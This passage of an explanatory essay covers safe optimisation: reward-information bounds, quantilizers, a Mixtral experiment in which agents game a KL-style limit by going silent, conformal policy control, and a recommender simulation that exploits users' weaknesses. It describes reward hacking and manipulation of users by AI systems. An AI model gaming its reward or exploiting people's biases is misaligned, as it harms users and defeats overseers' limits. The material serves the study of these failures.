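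They prove that a safe reward function has to contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

(1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance that a capable machine could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. D measures the gap between acceptable performance and the result of optimising a random objective. If acceptable performance is 0.5 and a random objective yields about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a trillion, the designer would have to supply about 290 gigabytes.

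The theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is tells you nothing about how good any other is. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but they argue that the groups would be about as hard to attain as single outcomes. That seems doubtful for the grid. No machine could bring about one exact record of every sensor reading, but "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt" covers a vast number of such records and is usually attainable.

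They also prove that even a machine with a poor reward function can do better than an uninformed one if it is constrained by the right amount. Their constraint pulls the machine towards harmless, uninformed behaviour, so the result supports limiting optimisation, but not copying people in particular.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a precise way to combine human behaviour with limited optimisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from the actions that remain, in proportion to their original probabilities. If the starting distribution is human behaviour, the quantilizer copies people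 when q is 1 and becomes a maximiser over the actions people might take as q approaches zero.

Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so it also rises by at most a factor of 1/q, even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful.

Suppose that one human trade in a million would crash the stock market, and that this trade also has the highest expected profit.

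| How the machine trades | Chance that it crashes the market |
|---|---|
| Copies people | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.0001 | 1 in 100 |
| Maximises profit | Certain |

This is a stronger safeguard than the penalty used in RLHF. Under that penalty, the probability of the overrated, worthless answer in the earlier example rose from 0.1% to 75%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could not raise it above 1%.

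Taylor's proposal also addresses the objection that a machine aiming only for "good enough" might build a maximiser to do the job. People rarely build maximisers, so a quantilizer rarely would either.

The guarantee assumes that whatever the utility function leaves out can only be harmful. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, works out what happens otherwise. If people's hidden effects average at least −k, and no single action has a hidden benefit above c, then

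average true performance ≥ average stated reward − k/q − (1 − q)c/q

Suppose that 99% of human actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other 1% have a hidden harm of 990. These cancel out, so people's behaviour looks harmless on average and k is 0. If the harmful actions also have the highest stated reward, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 always picks one of them and causes a harm of 990. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

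Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. One was a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward, and another was a pinball game in which a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Optimisers exploited the reward in all three tasks and did worse than quantilizers. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping task, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. If that is typical, most of the safety comes from copying people, and the extra optimisation often adds little.

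### Many decisions

A limit that keeps the risk of one decision low can still allow a high risk over many decisions. A human who takes a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of disaster, while a quantilizer at its limit of one in ten thousand per decision has a 63% chance over the same number of decisions.

Quantilizing each step separately gives weaker protection against disasters that take several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, each of which a person takes 1% of the time, so people complete all three once in a million attempts. A machine that quantilizes each step with q at 0.01 will take all three with certainty if each harmful step looks best at the time. Quantilizing once over whole plans would restore the bound of one in ten thousand, but that requires a good model of which long plans people would carry out. MIRI acknowledges in its summary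 that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Optimisation also brings diminishing benefits. A simple approximation to a quantilizer draws N actions from a model of human behaviour and takes the best, which multiplies any action's probability by at most N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that when the true quality of outputs follows a normal distribution, even selection by a perfect judge improves quality only in proportion to roughly the square root of log N. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises the best one from about 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above average, while the bound on harm becomes 100 times looser. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how, with an imperfect judge, the true quality of the chosen output can rise and then fall as N grows.

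Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that quantilizers are probably not worth using, because they restrict all of a system's planning, not just the dangerous part. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful, and that the sampling takes a lot of computation.

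### Imperfect imitations of people

The bound is relative to the distribution the machine uses, which in practice is a learned model of people. If the model gives a probability of one in a thousand to an action nobody would ever take, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 may take it one time in ten.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem is hard to avoid for the closely related method of penalising departures from a model of people. Its theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that might describe a person and gives shorter programs more weight. For any such program, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new event and then maximises reward. If the change takes 20 extra bits, the second program starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. Both programs fit the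 data from before the event equally well, so the imitator never rules the second one out.

An optimising machine can wait for the event and then act as the second program does. Its measured departure from the imitator will be at most 20 bits, however long it continues, even if no person would ever behave that way. More data does not solve the problem, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

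The researchers then looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained agents to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded them according to how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral played the student and was also the model of human behaviour. The researchers limited each agent's total departure from that model over a conversation to 10 or 20 units. A limit of 10 units still allows an agent to do something every time that Mixtral would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations.

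The agents learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They used most of their allowance to establish the silence in the first few turns, and continuing it took almost none. The agents with the larger allowance did this more fully. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's unaltered teacher to the agent with the larger allowance 89% of the time.

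Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps several plausible models of a person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models put an action at 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the machine asks a person for help the rest of the time. They prove that, with high probability, a machine that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the real person. The ideal version is impossible to compute, and nobody has yet tested a practical one.

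In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) instead use data to set the limit. They start with a policy whose risk is acceptable and a more ambitious one whose risk is unknown. They cap how many times more likely any action may be than under the safe policy, which is the same kind of limit as a quantilizer's 1/q. Starting with a low cap, they raise it step by step, estimating the risk each time from records of the safe policy's behaviour, and stop before the estimate exceeds the user's risk limit.

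In one test, a small language model searched for sequences that met hidden constraints, as a stand-in for designing molecules. Without a cap, soon over 80% of its proposals broke the constraints. A moderate cap kept violations near the chosen limit and slightly improved the best results, because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The method suits frequent, tolerable failures better than rare disasters. The moderate limits in that test allowed more than 60% of proposals to fail. To certify a risk of one in ten thousand, the method would need at least about ten thousand past observations. It also assumes that the situations the machine meets do not change. Its guarantee is an average, so it may fail badly for some kinds of user while holding overall.

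### What else a machine would copy

Even a perfect model of people includes the ways they harm each other. People lie, take revenge and seek power, and sometimes this gets them what they want. Suppose that one seller in 200 lies about a product, and that lying is the most profitable thing to do. A quantilizer that aims for profit with q = 0.01 picks at random from the most profitable 1% of what sellers do, so it will lie half the time.

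Much of what restrains people is also separate from how they make choices. A dishonest official gets tired, needs accomplices and can go to prison. A machine that chose as she does would face few of these limits, and thousands of copies of it could run at once. Human behaviour is a guide to what is safe for someone with human abilities, so it becomes less useful as the machine's abilities grow.

Copying can also make mistakes more uniform. If 60% of doctors misread a certain kind of scan, a patient who gets a second opinion has some chance of a different answer. A machine that has learned to give the majority's answer will misread every such scan, in every hospital that uses it.

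Inconsistency creates a different weakness, because anyone who knows about it can exploit it. Rewording an offer is easy, and more realistic than selling fruit in circles. A shopping assistant with the biases of the people in Kahneman and Tversky's gift problems would gamble much more often when the safe option sounded like a loss, so a seller could use that wording to get it to gamble more often. Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments suggest an even simpler method, which is to tell the assistant that people prefer the product. A coherent assistant is harder to manipulate in these ways, though it could still believe a lie.

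### Learning weaknesses as well as values

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a machine that learns from people may mistake their irrational habits for values and optimise for them. Even if it can distinguish habits from values, it may use the habits to manipulate people. They argue that knowing someone's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowing her values. A machine with its own aims that knows only her values has to offer her something she wants, but if it knows only her irrationalities, it can only exploit them.

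They illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day and earns reward if the user watches it to the end. Each video has five features that matter to the user's enjoyment and five that act as tricks, such as cliffhangers. The chance that she finishes it is

exp(−E − T)

where E is the squared distance between the video and her tastes, and T the squared distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. Her benefit is 10 − 100E, where 0 is what she would get from doing something else.

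Suppose one video has an E of 0.05 and a T of 0.75, and another has 0.13 for both. She would finish the first 45% of the time and gain 5 points from watching it. The system recommends the second, which she would finish 77% of the time, even though watching it makes her 3 points worse off.

In the simulation, a system with information about users' tastes and weaknesses got them to finish 77% of its videos and left them with an average of −2.4 points. A system that always chose the video they would most enjoy got them to finish only 46%, but left them with about +3 points. A system that started with information about only their tastes did less harm at first, then more as it learned their weaknesses.

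Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn values directly instead of learning people's biases and using them to infer values from behaviour. But the systems that started without information about those biases gradually came to act like the fully informed one, using only data on which videos people finished. Withholding the information therefore only delayed the harm. The harm came from the objective of keeping people watching, and the only system that benefited people had a different objective.

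Learning values from behaviour also requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

### An assistant for someone who wants to stop gambling

On a Monday, a man tells his digital assistant that he wants to stop gambling. On Friday night, he tells it to move $200 to his betting account. He has placed bets on six of the last ten Fridays.

| How the assistant decides | What it does on Friday night |
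|---|---|
| Copies the man | Moves the money on six Fridays in ten |
| Infers his preferences with the Boltzmann formula, then maximises | Moves the money every Friday |
| Minimises the number of bets he places, by any means | Locks him out of his savings or lies about his balance |
| Copies people who are good at helping gamblers | Usually declines, reminds him of his plan and suggests ringing a friend |

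The second assistant makes the mistake that Gorman and Armstrong describe. Because he bets more often than not, it infers that he likes betting, and then bets more consistently than he does. The first assistant doesn't help him, but it does less harm, so in this case a human-like chooser is safer than an optimiser with the wrong values.

The case for human-like choice is strongest for the third assistant, which has roughly the right goal. Suppose one good helper in a thousand would lock the man out of all his money, and that this is the surest way to prevent bets. A maximiser would do it every time, but a quantilizer based on good helpers, with q at 0.1, would do it at most 1% of the time. If the quantilizer were based on the man's own behaviour instead, and ranked actions by how pleased he would be that night, it would place the bet every time. Both quantilizers stay close to human behaviour,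 so the result depends on whose behaviour the designers chose.

Human inconsistency would make things worse. The man might ask for help to "win back" last week's $300, which makes not betting sound like accepting a loss. An assistant that shared the usual human willingness to gamble to avoid a loss would be most likely to help him bet when he was chasing his losses.

If a man tends to gamble on Friday nights, an accurate model of his weaknesses could help or harm him. His AI assistant could use it to suggest on Monday that he move his spare money somewhere he can't get at it by Friday. A betting company could use the same model to send him a free bet late on Friday night. Hiding his weaknesses from the assistant would prevent it from helping him this way, but wouldn't stop the betting company.

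### Norms for a role

It is reasonable to ask whether the man's preferences on Monday or on Friday should count, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI's design should not depend entirely on the answer. They argue that a person's preferences are a poor target for a general assistant because they change and depend on context. In their view, the assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, and every AI system should follow norms that suit its social role. The people affected by the system should negotiate and agree on those norms.

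Gamblers, their families, counsellors and banks might agree, for example, that the gambling assistant should never lie to the user, place a bet for someone who has asked for help to stop, or block access to money the user needs. The assistant could follow these rules on Friday without working out what the gambler really wants. The rules also limit what the assistant does, not how many bets the gambler places, so they give it no reason to look for extreme ways of preventing bets.

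Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the view they oppose *preferentist*. A preferentist could reply that these norms are worth having only because of what people care about. Preferences in Russell's broad sense include the man's wish to be told the truth and to keep control of his own money. On this view, the rules summarise the preferences of the people who negotiated them. The rules may also leave something out, as hand-written objectives do, and a machine that understood the reasons for them could handle cases nobody had foreseen.

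The reply is right that norms need a justification, but that does not make the preferences behind them easier to infer. The man's behaviour fits several accounts of what he wants, whereas people can read a rule against lying, argue about it and check whether an assistant obeys it.

Rules can still conflict. Suppose he says, on a calm Tuesday morning, that he has thought it over and would like to bet $20 a month. Respect for his decision favours letting him, but the rule against placing bets for someone who has asked for help forbids it. A preferentist would say that settling this requires weighing his freedom against the risk of a relapse, and that these weights are part of a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept some weighing of this kind, since they allow reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. They would object to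 letting the assistant infer the weights from his behaviour on past Fridays.
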